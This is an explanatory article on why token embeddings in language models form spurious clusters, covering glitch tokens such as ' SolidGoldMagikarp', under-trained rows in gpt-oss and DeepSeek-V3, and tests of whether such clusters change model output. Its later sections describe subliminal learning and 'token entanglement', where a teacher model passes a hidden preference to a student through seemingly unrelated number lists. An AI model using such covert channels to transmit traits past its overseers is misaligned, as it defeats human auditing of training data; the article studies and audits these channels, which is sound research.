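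Fan fiction is the better explanation only if the cluster has features that the other sources would not produce. Such features could come from differences in how often each source mentions a character. *Hagrid* is the sixth most mentioned character in the novels but isn't in the top ten on Reddit or AO3, while *Draco* rises to second on AO3. If *Draco* is central among the characters in a model's embeddings and *Hagrid* isn't, that would favour fan fiction over the novels. It would be weak evidence by itself, because the embeddings of frequent and rare names can differ for other reasons.

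A more systematic test is to train a small word2vec model on each candidate source, compute the cosines between all pairs of characters in each model, and see which set of cosines best matches the language model's. The list for *Potter* alone contains seven characters whose names are single tokens in GPT-2, which gives 21 pairs. Some pairs will have similar cosines in every source, so the useful ones are those whose cosines differ, such as two characters who are enemies in the novels and lovers in fan fiction. With so few pairs, the test can probably rule out a poor candidate but not choose between two similar ones. If one source matches clearly better, the next steps are to count its share of each name's contexts and to retrain without it.

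Ordinary given names may cluster for other reasons, because models group them by gender, period and language anyway. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of gender on the vectors of 470 American first names in four language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B. They found a gender direction from nine pairs of words such as *she* and *he*, leaving out names so that the direction would not depend on them. They then put each name into the same set of Wikipedia sentences, averaged its vectors, and took the dot product with the gender direction.

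In one set of results, the dot product correlated at 0.65 with the share of women among Americans who have the name, after a transformation to even out the distribution. Gender statistics therefore account for about 42% of the variation along that direction. The dot product alone also classified names as mostly female or mostly male with 68% to 81% accuracy, depending on the model, compared with about 50% for guessing.

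These vectors depend on context and come from inside the network, so the figures don't apply directly to the embedding matrix. But they show that a cluster of women's names is weak evidence of any particular source. A model trained on birth announcements, novels or news could learn the same division between women's and men's names. In Rowe and colleagues' fan fiction, *Hermione* was closest to other girls and women, as an ordinary women's name would probably be. The result for the novels is more distinctive, because it links *Hermione* with *Harry* and *Ron*, which are male names.

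The best evidence for a shared story is therefore a pair of names that gender, period and language would keep apart. One can measure how unusual a pair is by subtracting the average for similar pairs:

$$\Delta(a,b) = \cos(a,b) - \operatorname*{mean}_{(a',b')}\cos(a',b')$$

Here $a'$ has the same gender, period, language and approximate frequency as $a$, and $b'$ matches $b$ in the same way. For example, if *Edward* and *Bella*, the couple in the *Twilight* novels, had a centred cosine of 0.35 and a hundred matched pairs averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference would be five standard deviations and worth tracing. If the matched pairs averaged 0.33 instead, *Edward* and *Bella* would be about as close as other names of their kind, and there would be no extra similarity to trace to the novels. Choosing the pair for its story before looking at its cosine also avoids having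 to correct for a search through thousands of names.

Even a large difference can't distinguish between the *Twilight* novels, films, news coverage and fan fiction as the source, because they all pair the same two names. Matching names also won't remove the effect of famous people who share them. If *Donald* and *Melania* are close, for example, politics is a better explanation than fiction, and the contexts in the corpus should show this quickly.

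## Clusters left by repeated text, usernames and spam

The best-known spurious clusters in language models consist of glitch tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". People have traced most of these strings to particular forums, games and online shops. In most cases, the source explains only why a string is in the vocabulary, not why its token is close to the others. A token's position in the embedding matrix depends on the text the model trained on, which may hardly contain the string at all.

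### Usernames from a counting forum

On the Reddit forum r/counting, people take turns posting the next whole number, and a chart called the "Hall of Counters" ranks the most active members. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, matched six of GPT-2's glitch tokens to usernames on the chart: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " RandomRedditorWithNo", " Smartstocks", " Adinida" and " davidjl". The last comes from the username davidjl123, which could never become one token because GPT-2's tokenizer separates letters from digits before it merges anything.

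Six obscure names appearing on one chart is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the token IDs are further evidence of the match. Byte-pair encoding adds tokens in order of frequency, so a token's ID shows roughly how common the string was in the text used to build the tokenizer. " TheNitrome" has ID 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" has 42,090. Because the IDs are consecutive, no other pair in the corpus had a count between theirs. Every occurrence of the longer string also contains the shorter one, so almost every " TheNitrome" in that text must have been part of the username, although Nitrome is also a game studio.

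"GoldMagikarp" (42,202) and " SolidGoldMagikarp" (43,453) are further apart, probably because the name also appears on Reddit as "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", with no space before it. That form contains the shorter token but not the longer one, which starts with a space.

It is less clear which pages supplied the names. The chart prints each name once, so very many copies of it would have to exist to put six names in the vocabulary. A page of forum comments prints the author's name beside every comment. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* reports that davidjl123 has 163,477 posts on r/counting, the most of any member, and that " davidjl" has ID 23,282, far lower than the other names' IDs given here. We would expect that order if the posts were the source. But OpenAI has not published the text the tokenizer was trained on, and at least one file on GitHub, a code-sharing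 site, also lists five of the names together.

Some usernames in the vocabulary come from outside this forum. " petertodd" and " gmaxwell" match the online names of two Bitcoin developers, but nobody has established why they were frequent enough to become tokens.

### Names from Puzzle & Dragons

Another group of glitch tokens comes from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. Rumbelow and Watkins started from " Leilan", a character's name, and searched the web for it and for other strings they could not explain.

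| Token | What they found |
|---|---|
| 龍喚士 | "Dragon caller", a frequent term on the game's Japanese site |
| Dragonbound | A term that appears beside "Dragon Caller" on the American site |
| 龍契士 | Apparently the Japanese for "Dragonbound" |
| Mechdragon, Skydragon | Two series of dragon characters |
| TAMADRA | A rare monster |
| aterasu, uyomi | The ends of Amaterasu and Tsukuyomi, Japanese deities who appear in the game |

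They later added ゼウス (Zeus), 裏覚醒 (a term for upgrading a character) and サーティワン ("thirty-one"). A reader called DKPL explained that the game once ran a promotion in Japan with the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins, with seven items whose names began with サーティワン. They first included "DragonMagazine" in the group but dropped it because it seems to come from a magazine about role-playing games.

Rumbelow and Watkins found fan fiction only after they had traced the tokens to the game. Some of the stories feature Leilan, and one describes her and an archangel fighting Satan. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that such stories might have influenced what GPT-3 wrote when given " Leilan", but did not propose them as the reason the token exists. Names of promotional items and monster series fit a game database or wiki much better than they fit stories. A commenter who knows the game also recalled several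 large English sites about it that have since disappeared. The game is therefore a well-supported source, but which pages the tokens came from is a guess.

The same commenter pointed out that Leilan is one of a set of five characters, and that the other four names, such as Haku, also occur in other contexts. If a name from the game is common elsewhere, the model learns it from that other text, so the name won't show up in a search for glitch tokens. The group therefore contains only words from the game that are rare elsewhere.

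### Why the source does not explain the closeness

The researchers named the game's tokens the "Dragon Cluster", but they sorted them by hand according to source and didn't measure distances. When they ran k-means on the embedding matrix, the odd tokens tended to gather in a few groups of their own. But many of the odd tokens come from unrelated sources. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a username, " Mechdragon" is a monster, and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" is a field in an online shop's software. If similar contexts had produced these groups, we would expect usernames and monsters to be in separate groups.

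Lack of training explains the mixture better. " TheNitromeFan" was clearly common in the text used to build the tokenizer, yet according to Neel Nanda it never appears in OpenWebText, the public imitation of GPT-2's training text. If the model rarely has to predict a token, training moves that token's embedding along with those of all the other wrong answers, whatever the token means. Two names from one forum can therefore end up near each other, and near the name of a monster, because the model rarely had to predict any of them.

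The embeddings could show whether sharing a source brings tokens closer together than lack of training alone does. The table lists nine tokens from Puzzle & Dragons, including " Leilan" but not its later companions. These form 36 pairs with each other and 54 pairs with the six usernames. If both sets have the same average centred cosine, lack of training is enough to explain the closeness. If the pairs from the game are clearly closer, the model must have learned something about the game. The comparison should use tokens with similar counts, because the rarest tokens are likely to have moved together the most.

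No one seems to have published the comparison, but there is some reason to expect a difference. *Glitch Token Catalog* describes how Lao Mein, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, prompted GPT-2 with only ーン, a pair of Japanese characters on the original list of glitch tokens. The model mostly continued with text about Puzzle & Dragons, including 裏覚醒. GPT-2 must have seen some text about the game in training, so these tokens may be close partly because they share contexts.

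### Pieces the tokenizer leaves behind

A token can also be rare in the model's training text even if nobody removed anything from that text. Lao Mein counted how many of OpenWebText's 20,610 files, each containing several hundred web pages, included each GPT-2 token. Some of the rarest tokens were fragments of very common words.

| Fragment | ID | Files | Longer token | ID | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
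| " practition" | 17,629 | 13 | " practitioner" | 32,110 | 9,942 |
| "ortunately" | 4,690 | 14 | "Fortunately" | 31,276 | 15,667 |
| " volunte" | 7,105 | 34 | " volunteer" | 13,904 | 20,037 |
| " behavi" | 6,598 | 65 | " behaviour" | 9,172 | 20,497 |

The file counts understate the contrast, because a file counts once however many of its pages contain the token. If pages with the token are spread at random over $F$ files and $f$ of the files contain it, the number of pages is roughly

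$$N \approx -F\,\ln\!\left(1-\frac{f}{F}\right)$$

This gives about 13,600 pages for " practitioner" and 13 for " practition", so the longer token is about a thousand times more common.

Byte-pair encoding routinely produces such fragments because it builds long tokens from shorter ones. It first created " practition", which at that stage occurred in every *practitioner* and *practitioners*. It then joined the fragment with *ers* and later with *er*. After that, the tokenizer used the longer tokens wherever they fitted, but the fragment stayed in the vocabulary. The 13 remaining files contain misspellings such as *practitioneers*, unusual forms such as *practitioned*, and words broken at the end of a line.

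The token " practition" comes from the word *practitioner*, though Rumbelow and Watkins had guessed that its origin would probably remain a mystery. No text about practitioners is missing from the corpus. GPT-4o's tokenizer contains the same fragment and both longer tokens, so the pattern isn't limited to the text used to build GPT-2's vocabulary.

When a rare fragment turns up in a cluster, it therefore helps to look up the longer tokens that contain it. If those are common in the model's training text, the fragment is a by-product of the tokenizer. If they are rare too, as with " TheNitromeFan", the tokenizer was trained on something that the model's training text mostly lacks. The difference between the fragment's ID and the longer token's ID is a less reliable guide. The difference is small for " TheNitrome" because that string had only one continuation. The fragment " practition" also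 hardly ever occurs alone, but its difference is more than 6,000 because its occurrences were split between two longer words.

Lao Mein found that " practition" and "ortunately" behave like glitch tokens while most of the other fragments do not, and put the limit at roughly 15 files, a rule of thumb based on a few examples. If lack of training determines where " practition" lies, the token should be closer to old usernames than to " practitioner". One lookup in GPT-2's embedding matrix would show whether it is.

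### A few pages with thousands of copies

A token can occur often but in very few files. The *Glitch Token Catalog* shows this concentration for several tokens by giving the number of occurrences in each file.

| Token | Files | Occurrences | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run of 64 characters alternating Ã and Â | 26 | 9,468 | Old comments on archive.org |
| "@#&" | 25 | 3,331, of which 3,299 in one file | A script for a Minecraft mod |
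| "ÛÛ" | 3 | 1,143 | Descriptions of pirated games on torrent sites |
| "UCHIJ" | 5 | 880 | Minecraft crash logs |
| "catentry" | 4 | 456 | Stock lists from online shops |
| "EngineDebug" | 3 | 303 | Error logs from games |

The repeated Ã and Â characters come from a common text-encoding error. In OpenWebText, only archive.org has runs of 16 characters or more, though other sites have short ones. Lao Mein concludes that the longest of these tokens probably entered the vocabulary because of archive.org.

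Unlike a username that is missing from the model's training text, a token like "UCHIJ", which occurs 880 times in OpenWebText, probably appeared hundreds of times in GPT-2's training text, but almost only in Minecraft crash logs, where "AAAA" always follows it. Its vector could be well trained yet reflect only those logs. If its neighbours are other strings from such logs, the cluster is corpus-driven, and removing duplicate logs before training should weaken it. Classifying tokens by file count alone would wrongly group "UCHIJ" with " practition".

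A count of zero in OpenWebText can also be misleading. "EStream", "cffffcc" and "assetsadobe" never occur in it, yet GPT-2 continues each of them in a consistent way. After "EStream" it writes "Control", which matches a name in a Python library for the game store Steam. After "cffffcc" it almost always writes "00" and then computer code. The completed string is a code for yellow that World of Warcraft players use to colour text. GPT-2 could hardly have learned these continuations without training on the strings, so its training text must have contained pages that OpenWebText lacks.

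"assetsadobe" also shows how token IDs can help identify a source. Rumbelow and Watkins could not find the exact string online and wondered whether it came from a hack. Lao Mein noticed that its ID is only about two away from that of "natureconservancy". Neighbouring IDs mean that two strings were about equally common in the tokenizer's training text, as two parts of one web address would be if a site repeated it on every page. GPT-2's continuation also pointed to the website of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity. The two clues are independent, but similar IDs alone would be weak evidence because thousands of unrelated strings have similar counts.

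Lao Mein found no convincing source for one pair of tokens, "?????-" and "?????-?????-". The shorter token appeared three times, apparently where a web page had failed to display an embedded tweet. At least one of those tweets was in Hindi, so the question marks may have replaced letters that the page's software could not handle.

### How common glitch tokens are

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, looked for glitch tokens on a larger scale. They tested seven models, which use three vocabularies with a total of 182,517 entries. They asked a model to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and state its length. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks, and found 7,895 of them.

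They then mapped the embeddings of Llama 2 7B Chat to two dimensions and found that most of its glitch tokens lay close together, which agrees with the earlier finding for GPT-2 and GPT-J. But a two-dimensional map can distort distances greatly, and they did not compare the glitch tokens with equally rare tokens that the model handled correctly, so rare tokens in general may gather there. The detector they built on this clustering found 63.2% of the glitch tokens on average, so a substantial minority may lie elsewhere.

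Their definition is much broader than the one needed to explain a cluster. Llama 2 7B and 13B have the same vocabulary, and Meta trained both on the same mix of text, but their lists of glitch tokens overlap by only about a third (1,070 tokens). The lists should be nearly identical if the glitch tokens were those missing from that text. Most of the listed tokens are probably ones that a particular model can't spell or measure.

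Counts in real text support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues measured how often each model's glitch tokens occur in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. On average, they made up 3.39% of the tokens in Alpaca-52k and just over 2% in each of two versions of ShareGPT. These collections are used for fine-tuning, so the figures don't show how often the tokens occurred in pretraining text. But Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on conversations from ShareGPT, and its glitch tokens occur about 19 million times in the larger version, too often to be under-trained. Li and colleagues conclude that glitch tokens are frequent in real data, which is true under their definition but not for tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp".

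Lao Mein's counts include a similar exception. The token ".[" is on the original list of glitch tokens but appears in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, mostly where a reference number follows a sentence. Being on a list of glitch tokens is therefore not enough evidence that a token's neighbours result from lack of training. That explanation also needs support from the token's count in the corpus, or at least from the length of its row.

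### Very short and very long rows in gpt-oss

OpenAI's models since GPT-4o share a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. In August 2025 the company released the weights of gpt-oss, which made it possible to study how one of these models represents the vocabulary. About 936 rows of the input matrix, mainly those for reserved entries and unused byte values, have a length of about 2. The longest row, for " accordingly", has a length of 246.7.

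Some readers took weight decay to be the cause. Others objected that developers often exempt embeddings from weight decay, and OpenAI has not published its settings. For a row with no gradient, the length after training is approximately

$$\|e_{\text{end}}\| \approx \|e_{\text{start}}\|\;\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_t \eta_t\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. Without decay, $\lambda$ is zero and the row keeps its starting length. In gpt-oss's 2,880 dimensions, a length of 2 corresponds to random entries with a standard deviation of 0.037, a plausible starting value. A longer starting row that later shrank would look the same, so the rows' length can't reveal how many steps the training took. In either case, the short rows belong to tokens with little or no training, so the objection affects the mechanism but not the identification.

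If each row started from its own random values, these tokens would be close by straight-line distance (about 2.8 apart) but not by cosine. Another suggestion was that all rows started from one common value plus a little noise, which would make the cosines between them high. Measuring those cosines would distinguish between the two explanations.

Some of the longest rows are harder to explain. Among tokens with characters outside the basic English set, the longest rows are for words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, and Chinese phrases that advertise lotteries and adult websites. The row for one phrase, which means "only fine things here", has a length of 212.4. These tokens are also far from the average of all embeddings, unlike the glitch tokens in GPT-J.

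One way to test whether a model has seen such a token is to ask for a translation. Five OpenAI models each tried four times to translate 49 of the Chinese tokens with long embedding rows and name their language. GPT-5 was right every time for 18 tokens and never right for 19. Claude 4, the control, was right every time, so the phrases can be translated. The simplest explanation is that GPT-5's training text contained the phrases it recognised but probably not the others.

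The lengths of the rows cast doubt on the second half of that conclusion. One lottery phrase has a row of length 207.7, yet all five models failed on it in every attempt. gpt-oss has separate input and output matrices, so an input row changes only when its token appears, apart from any decay. This phrase's row is about 100 times as long as those of unused tokens, so it must have had many updates. The phrase therefore very likely appeared in gpt-oss's training text, but in places that didn't reveal its meaning, such as a long list of similar phrases.

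GitHub has spam pages that contain these phrases and blocklists that programs use to filter offensive text. Tokens with more GitHub search results tended to be easier for the models to translate (a rank correlation of 0.448). This makes GitHub a possible source, but phrases that are common on the web are usually common on GitHub too. A better test would compare phrases that are equally common on the web but differ in how often they occur on GitHub.

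Critics also objected to the claim that GPT-5 had learned from adult websites. They suggested that, besides blocklists, the sites' phrases could have come from hacked pages that display spam or from advertisements that pirates insert into film subtitles. Defenders replied that the claim was only that GPT-5 had learned phrases that come from adult websites, which didn't require OpenAI to have collected the sites themselves. The evidence supports that narrower claim but doesn't show which pages supplied the phrases.

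Odd strings usually cluster because they got little training, but these tokens may be an exception. Those with long embedding rows reportedly have a higher average cosine with one another, but no figure or comparison with other Chinese tokens has been published. If the model saw lottery phrases mostly in lists of other lottery phrases, they would all fit the same contexts, and the cluster would come from the training text.

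*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) makes a similar distinction for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. It breaks the model's output matrix into directions ranked by singular value and finds clusters of objectionable words along some of the highest-ranked ones. The paper concludes that these words were over-represented in the training text, whereas glitch tokens are under-represented.

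A strong direction is only indirect evidence of frequency, however. The square of the singular value for a direction $u$ is

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_i (e_i\cdot u)^2$$

where $e_i$ is the vector of token $i$. A hundred tokens with a component of 3 along $u$ contribute as much as 900 tokens with a component of 1. Since training also pushes the tokens that are never correct in a common direction, a large group of them could produce a large singular value as well. Counting the words in a corpus would be a more direct test, but Alibaba has not published Qwen2.5's.

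### DeepSeek-V3 and later models

The vocabulary of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with open weights, has similar leftovers. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) describes a search that used two prompts to test whether the model could repeat 70,698 of its 128,000 tokens. The search left out Chinese tokens and tokens that did not display properly. It also missed some tokens because the prompts put each token in quotation marks, which can make the tokenizer split a string differently. The reasoning model R1 is built on V3 and has the same anomalies.

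Many of the tokens it found were fragments, such as "CHANTABILITY" from "MERCHANTABILITY" and "VERTISEMENT" from "ADVERTISEMENT". "MERCHANTABILITY" in capitals is a standard word in the licence notices that programmers copy into their code. "CHANTABILITY" is also in the vocabulary of OpenAI's recent models. Repeated text can evidently leave the same fragment in the vocabularies of two unrelated developers, so finding it in both is not evidence that either model learned anything from it.

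The search also found around a hundred non-English tokens, many of them in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. The model sometimes replaced one of these, "kasarangang" ("moderate"), with "°C" or "temperature". The post suggests this is because Cebuano Wikipedia often uses the word to describe temperatures. A bot wrote most of that encyclopedia's articles from templates, using databases such as GeoNames, which would explain how a Cebuano adjective became common enough to be a token. The model also gave "GeoNames" as one of its replies to another of these words. The templates are a good candidate for the source, but nobody has counted how often the words appear in DeepSeek's training data, which is not public.

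"kasarangang" also shows that a token can cause errors without being completely untrained, since the model must have learned its link to temperature from text that contained the word. Other words, such as "referentziak", led the model to produce nothing, copy the previous word or pick something that suited the context. The post suggests that these words had few or no examples in training and occupy similar parts of the embedding space, but this is a guess, as it did not examine the embeddings. Since the weights are public, one could check whether the Cebuano words are closer to each other than to "CHANTABILITY". If so, the closeness probably comes from the articles they share and not just from lack of training.

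The post gives no origin for " Nameeee", and for "EDMFunc" it suggests only a similarly named component of Microsoft's .NET software. The tokens "everydaycalculation" and "numbersaplenty" look like the names of mathematics websites, and the model tended to replace both with names of similar sites. These replacements are a reasonable clue to the tokens' source, though a model that had learned only a little about each token could also associate it with mathematics.

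*GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes repairing glitch tokens in finished models by splitting them into other tokens. Apparently, no published work has traced a cluster in a model released in 2026 to its training text.

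## Whether the clusters change what a model says

Two tokens can have close vectors in the embedding matrix and still lead to quite different output. Many layers of computation transform an input vector, and an output vector affects the result only through its dot product with the state those layers produce. Whether a spurious cluster matters depends on what those layers compute, so finding out requires testing the model's output.

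### Why later layers can separate close vectors

Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 still differ by a vector of length $\sqrt{2-2(0.9)}$, or about 0.45. Attention and feed-forward layers multiply their input by large learned matrices, which can amplify this difference and shrink what the two vectors share. Attention also adds information from the context. In an article about programming, it adds information about software to the state for *Ruby*, even if the rows nearest to *Ruby* belong to characters in a television series.

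On the output side, suppose the unembeddings $e_a$ and $e_b$ of two names, $a$ and $b$, have equal length and a cosine of $c$. If moving the state $h$ in the direction of $e_a$ raises the score of $a$ by $x$, it raises the score of $b$ by $cx$. With $c = 0.5$ and $x = 6$, $b$ becomes $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely relative to a token perpendicular to $a$, but about 20 times less likely relative to $a$. A spurious neighbour would therefore mostly be an improbable alternative that readers rarely see. The layers can prevent even this rise in $b$'s score by also moving $h$ away from $e_b$, and training pushes them to do so if $b$ is often a wrong answer in those contexts.

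### Early tests on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J

The best-known early evidence that odd tokens affect output is Rumbelow and Watkins's repetition test. GPT-2 and GPT-J failed to repeat glitch tokens much more often than ordinary words. GPT-2 small repeated 89 of 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits, GPT-2 XL repeated 94, and GPT-J repeated all 100. The models had probably never seen these strings, and could presumably copy them because the tokenizer split them into familiar pieces, so the strangeness of a string doesn't explain the failures. But the glitch tokens were probably under-trained as well as oddly placed, and the test can't show how much each contributed to the failures.

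Some of GPT-3's replies replaced one glitch token with another. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked it to repeat 龍喚士, it could answer " Dragonbound", but when they asked for " Dragonbound", it always answered "Deity". Closeness between the tokens' embeddings could explain this one-way substitution, because a token's nearest neighbour can have a nearer neighbour of its own. But both strings come from the same game, so GPT-3 may instead have learned a link between them in its later layers. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without GPT-3's embeddings. Land and Bartolo have since run repetition tests on newer models, but to find under-trained tokens, not to see whether models confuse neighbours.

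Watkins later moved vectors in GPT-J and prompted the model to define them. He started with random points that belong to no token, added random vectors of increasing length, and collected 100 definitions at each length. At length 0.1, most definitions stayed the same word for word, but they changed more often as the length increased. He then did the same with ten ordinary words, including *trumpet*, *thief* and *DNA*. When he kept each moved vector at its original distance from the centroid, almost no trace of the word's definition remained once the vector was more than 1 from its starting point.

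A typical GPT-J token lies about 1 from the centroid. Moving it by 0.1 leaves a centred cosine of 0.995 with the original vector, and moving it by 1 leaves 0.5. Most interesting neighbours have cosines between these two values. A random vector of length 0.45 has a component of only about 0.007 along any given direction in 4,096 dimensions, so adding it hardly disturbs the features that later layers use. A real neighbour at the same distance may differ from the word in exactly those features. Watkins's results therefore show how much random noise GPT-J tolerates, but not how easily it mistakes one token for another.

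### Token entanglement

A more recent proposal concerns unrelated tokens whose output probabilities rise together. It came out of work on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference to another through seemingly unrelated data. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and have it write lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those lists then prefers owls too. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) suggested that *owl* and certain numbers are "entangled". A model has far more tokens than dimensions, so its unembeddings can't all be perpendicular. If two overlap, raising the probability of one token also raises the other's.

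Researchers told Qwen2.5 7B Instruct that it loved owls, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the numbers with the highest probability as the answer, one of which was "087". They then told the model that it loved the number 087 and asked again. The token *owl*, which had a probability of 1% without the prompt, became one of the five most likely answers. When the prompt used the number 23, the probability of *cat* rose from 1% to 90%. Prompts of this kind worked for 12 of 18 animals.

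Zur and colleagues also checked the number lists from the original research on subliminal learning. For most animals, the entangled numbers were more frequent in that animal's lists than in the other animals' lists. When they prevented GPT-4.1 nano from choosing any token with a probability below 5%, the success rate for passing on a preference for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. Unlikely tokens therefore seem to carry some but not all of the preference.

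These experiments show that the probabilities are linked, but they don't show that overlapping unembeddings are the cause. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Fabien Roger asked for a direct test, such as measuring the cosine between *owl* and "087" or removing the direction that distinguishes *owl* from another animal. Another reader objected that having limited dimensions doesn't force much overlap, because a large space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular vectors. Among 1,110 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to *owl* would have a cosine with it of only about 0.06, so a much higher cosine would have to come from training.

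There is some evidence that training produces such overlaps. *Probability Signature* (2025) reports that, in models trained on different subsets of the Pile, tokens with similar next-token distributions had similar embeddings. In the model trained on one subset, a group of tokens most often followed by "\*" or ")" had high cosine similarities with one another. The exception was "/e", which never occurred in that subset.

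Even a small overlap could affect a long list of numbers. If a prompt raises the score of *owl* by 10, a number whose vector has the same length and a cosine of 0.06 with *owl* gains 0.6. This multiplies its probability relative to a perpendicular number by 1.8, a difference that would be easy to detect over about 30,000 sampled numbers. But an overlap this small can't explain the result for *cat*. Going from 1% to 90% requires the score of *cat* to rise by 6.8 relative to the other answers. At a cosine of 0.06, the number's own score would have to rise by more than 100.

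A model can also learn a link between a number and an animal from its training text when their unembeddings don't overlap. One commenter said that several chatbots associated 121 with owls, perhaps because plate 121 in a nineteenth-century book of American birds shows a snowy owl. The effect was weak when the commenter tried again. A model could store such an association in its later layers, as it stores other facts.

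### What the measured cosines predict

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, compared the cosines with the models' answers for 18 animals and the 1,110 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary that are numbers of one to three digits. For each animal, Velmurugan measured its cosine with each number and its log probability after a prompt about loving that number, then correlated the two across all the numbers. The average correlation was 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter model, so the cosines account for roughly 4% and 1% of the variation. Subtracting the average correlation for the other animals' cosines leaves 0.155 and 0.046. The overlap therefore predicts very little about the answers, especially in the larger model.

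The result for Qwen is harder to reconcile with the original explanation. Qwen3 represents each digit as a separate token, so "087" has no row of its own in the unembedding matrix. If Qwen2.5 does the same, an overlap between the rows for *owl* and "087" can't have caused the effect that Zur and colleagues observed in that model. Velmurugan also tested whether the numbers that each animal prompt makes more likely make that animal more likely in return. The correlations were 0.109 and 0.085 in the two Llama models but about −0.05 in two small Qwen3 models.

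Averaging the log probabilities over the digits made the Qwen correlations positive (0.097 and 0.233), but only because it mixed numbers of different lengths. Once Velmurugan adjusted for length, the correlations were slightly negative again. Comparing one-token names with names split into several tokens could produce the same false result.

Two models with almost the same output vectors can also behave very differently. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, whose unembeddings correlate at 0.979. They prompted each model with "you love" and a number, then divided the probability of each of 20 animals by its probability with no prompt. The highest ratio across the numbers they tested was above 1 for 18 animals in the instruction-tuned model but for only 1 in the base model. So a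 number does not always make an animal more likely just because their vectors are close. The base model may not treat "you love 23" as an instruction.

Comparing with an empty prompt doesn't show whether the number matters, since any sentence about loving something might make animals more likely. Chauhan and Shah propose a neutral prompt, such as "the number is 23", as the next test. They also extended the measurement to 56 animals. The ratio was above 1 for 52 of them, but the absolute probability rose for only 41. A ratio above 1 means that the probability rose, so the two counts must come from different numbers or prompts, and 41 is the safer figure.

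*Was it owl a dream* reports a small experiment that also raises doubts about entanglement. It used the logit lens, which multiplies the state after each layer by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it favours. As Llama 3.2 1B processed a prompt about loving an animal, the extra score for that animal rose by an average of 0.18 per layer. For the five most "entangled" numbers per animal, the average rise was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Numbers as a whole also shifted together. With *peacock*, the most affected numbers all gained about 9, while with *octopus* even the highest change was −0.06. The "entangled" numbers may therefore just be the top of a random spread. The experiment took one night, and its author calls it inconclusive. A cosine of 0.06 would predict a rise of only about 0.01 per layer, so the nearly flat scores do not rule out a small overlap.

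### Reading hidden vectors by their nearest tokens

Spurious clusters can mislead researchers even if they never change a model's answer. Researchers use the logit lens and several other methods to interpret a vector inside the network by listing the tokens whose embeddings have the highest dot products with it. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended this approach to the weights of attention and feed-forward layers, mainly in GPT-2 Medium. They kept only the top of each list because 50,000 scores are too many to read.

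If a hidden vector $x$ points mostly along the row of one token, its list will resemble that token's neighbour list. Suppose the state in an article about a chemist called Weiss points towards *Weiss*. In GPT-2, *Pyrrha* and *Jaune* could then appear in the list as well, and a reader might conclude that the model has linked the chemist to the web series *RWBY*. To check this, one can subtract the part of token $b$'s score that comes from its overlap with the main token $a$:

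$$r_b = e_b\cdot x - \frac{e_a\cdot e_b}{\|e_a\|^2}\,(e_a\cdot x)$$

If the rows have equal length and a cosine of 0.5, and *Weiss* scores 10 while *Pyrrha* scores 5, then $r_b$ is zero. The vector contains no evidence of *Pyrrha* beyond its evidence of *Weiss*. A clearly positive $r_b$ would mean that something else in the vector raises *Pyrrha*'s score.

The lists do contain useful information. When Dar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge film reviews, the changes in its weights corresponded to words that express opinions about films. They also tried to transfer a fine-tuned classifier's weights to another model through the vocabulary, and in 30% of attempts the resulting classifier reached 70% accuracy without further training. These tests draw on many tokens at once, so they don't show that each entry in a short list is meaningful.

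Vocabulary readings can also miss information that determines the answer. Velmurugan ran Llama on two prompts with different numbers, copied the state at the answer position from one run into the other, and let the model finish its computation. With the state copied halfway through the layers, the animal scores in the 70-billion-parameter model mostly followed the copied state, with a coefficient of 0.77 (1 would mean complete control). In the smaller model, the coefficient was 0.04. Reading the states with the output matrix showed no clear difference between the two models.

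### Removing what the cluster shares

One can test whether closeness causes an effect by editing the vectors and measuring how the output changes. Madl (2026) did this in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*. Madl fine-tuned a teacher model to favour one token, such as " seven", and trained a student model to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on random text. The student's training objective excluded the favoured token, but in Pythia-410M the student's probability for it still rose from 0.00007 to about 0.5.

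Madl then edited the token's unembedding $e$ by removing every component that lies in the space spanned by its nearest neighbours:

$$e' = e - P_N\,e$$

where $P_N$ is the projection onto that space. The probability fell below 0.001, while the model's predictions on ordinary text stayed the same. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions had no effect. In Pythia-6.9B, the edit reduced the probability from 0.54 to almost zero.

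The random subspace is a weak control, though, because removing it changes the row much less than removing the neighbours' directions does. In a model with 1,024 dimensions, 40 random dimensions contain on average about 4% of a vector's squared length. Madl acknowledges that the edit shortens the row and therefore also ran tests that leave the row unchanged. Excluding the 100 nearest neighbours from the student's training objective reduced the probability from 0.49 to 0.03, while excluding 100 random tokens of similar frequency left it at 0.49. This is more convincing evidence that the neighbours carried the preference.

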